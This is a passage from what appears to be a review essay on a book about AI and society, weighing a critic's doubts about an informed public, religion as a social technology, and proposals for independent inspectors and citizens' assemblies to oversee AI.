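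White doubts that the public will become informed enough. He points to chapter 15, where the authors describe young people who are always online, easily distracted and slow to form an identity. He thinks Western culture seems to be preparing people for dystopia, and that the authors deliberately set this likelihood aside to concentrate on what AI could do for us. Yet he also calls studying these problems a "civic duty", which is stronger than João Caraça's "act of citizenship". Relying on this duty is a weak plan if most people are becoming less able to fulfil it.

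White's main objection is that the book overlooks religion as a technology. He argues that people made religions to keep a whole population moving towards a common good from birth to death. The book touches on this in chapter 16, which connects the word "religion" with binding people together and credits Islam with uniting the Arab tribes. White is more interested in what could replace the old religions, and he turns to Plato's *Republic*, which discusses which stories and songs an ideal city should have.

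Religion could guide people who had no time or training to examine the arguments for it. That makes it attractive to someone who has given up on an informed public, but a poor model for citizens who are supposed to demand reasons. In chapter 20, Pereira and Lopes say that many people do not know they are enslaved and need liberating. Someone who believes this could easily be tempted to make the public's decisions for it, much as the founders of the city in the *Republic* choose the stories for everyone else.

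The civic argument works better if it requires less of each citizen. Most people can't audit a bank, so they rely on auditors. Public control of AI would need inspectors, journalists, unions and patients' groups who understand the systems and don't depend on the companies, and enough voters who care about what they find. For questions of value, a country could also choose a hundred people by lot, pay them to spend several weekends hearing evidence and arguing, and require parliament to answer their proposals. This would not depend on Lukács's passive majority changing first, but parliament would have to take the proposals seriously, because being well informed did not ensure that the scientists who warned about the bomb were heeded.
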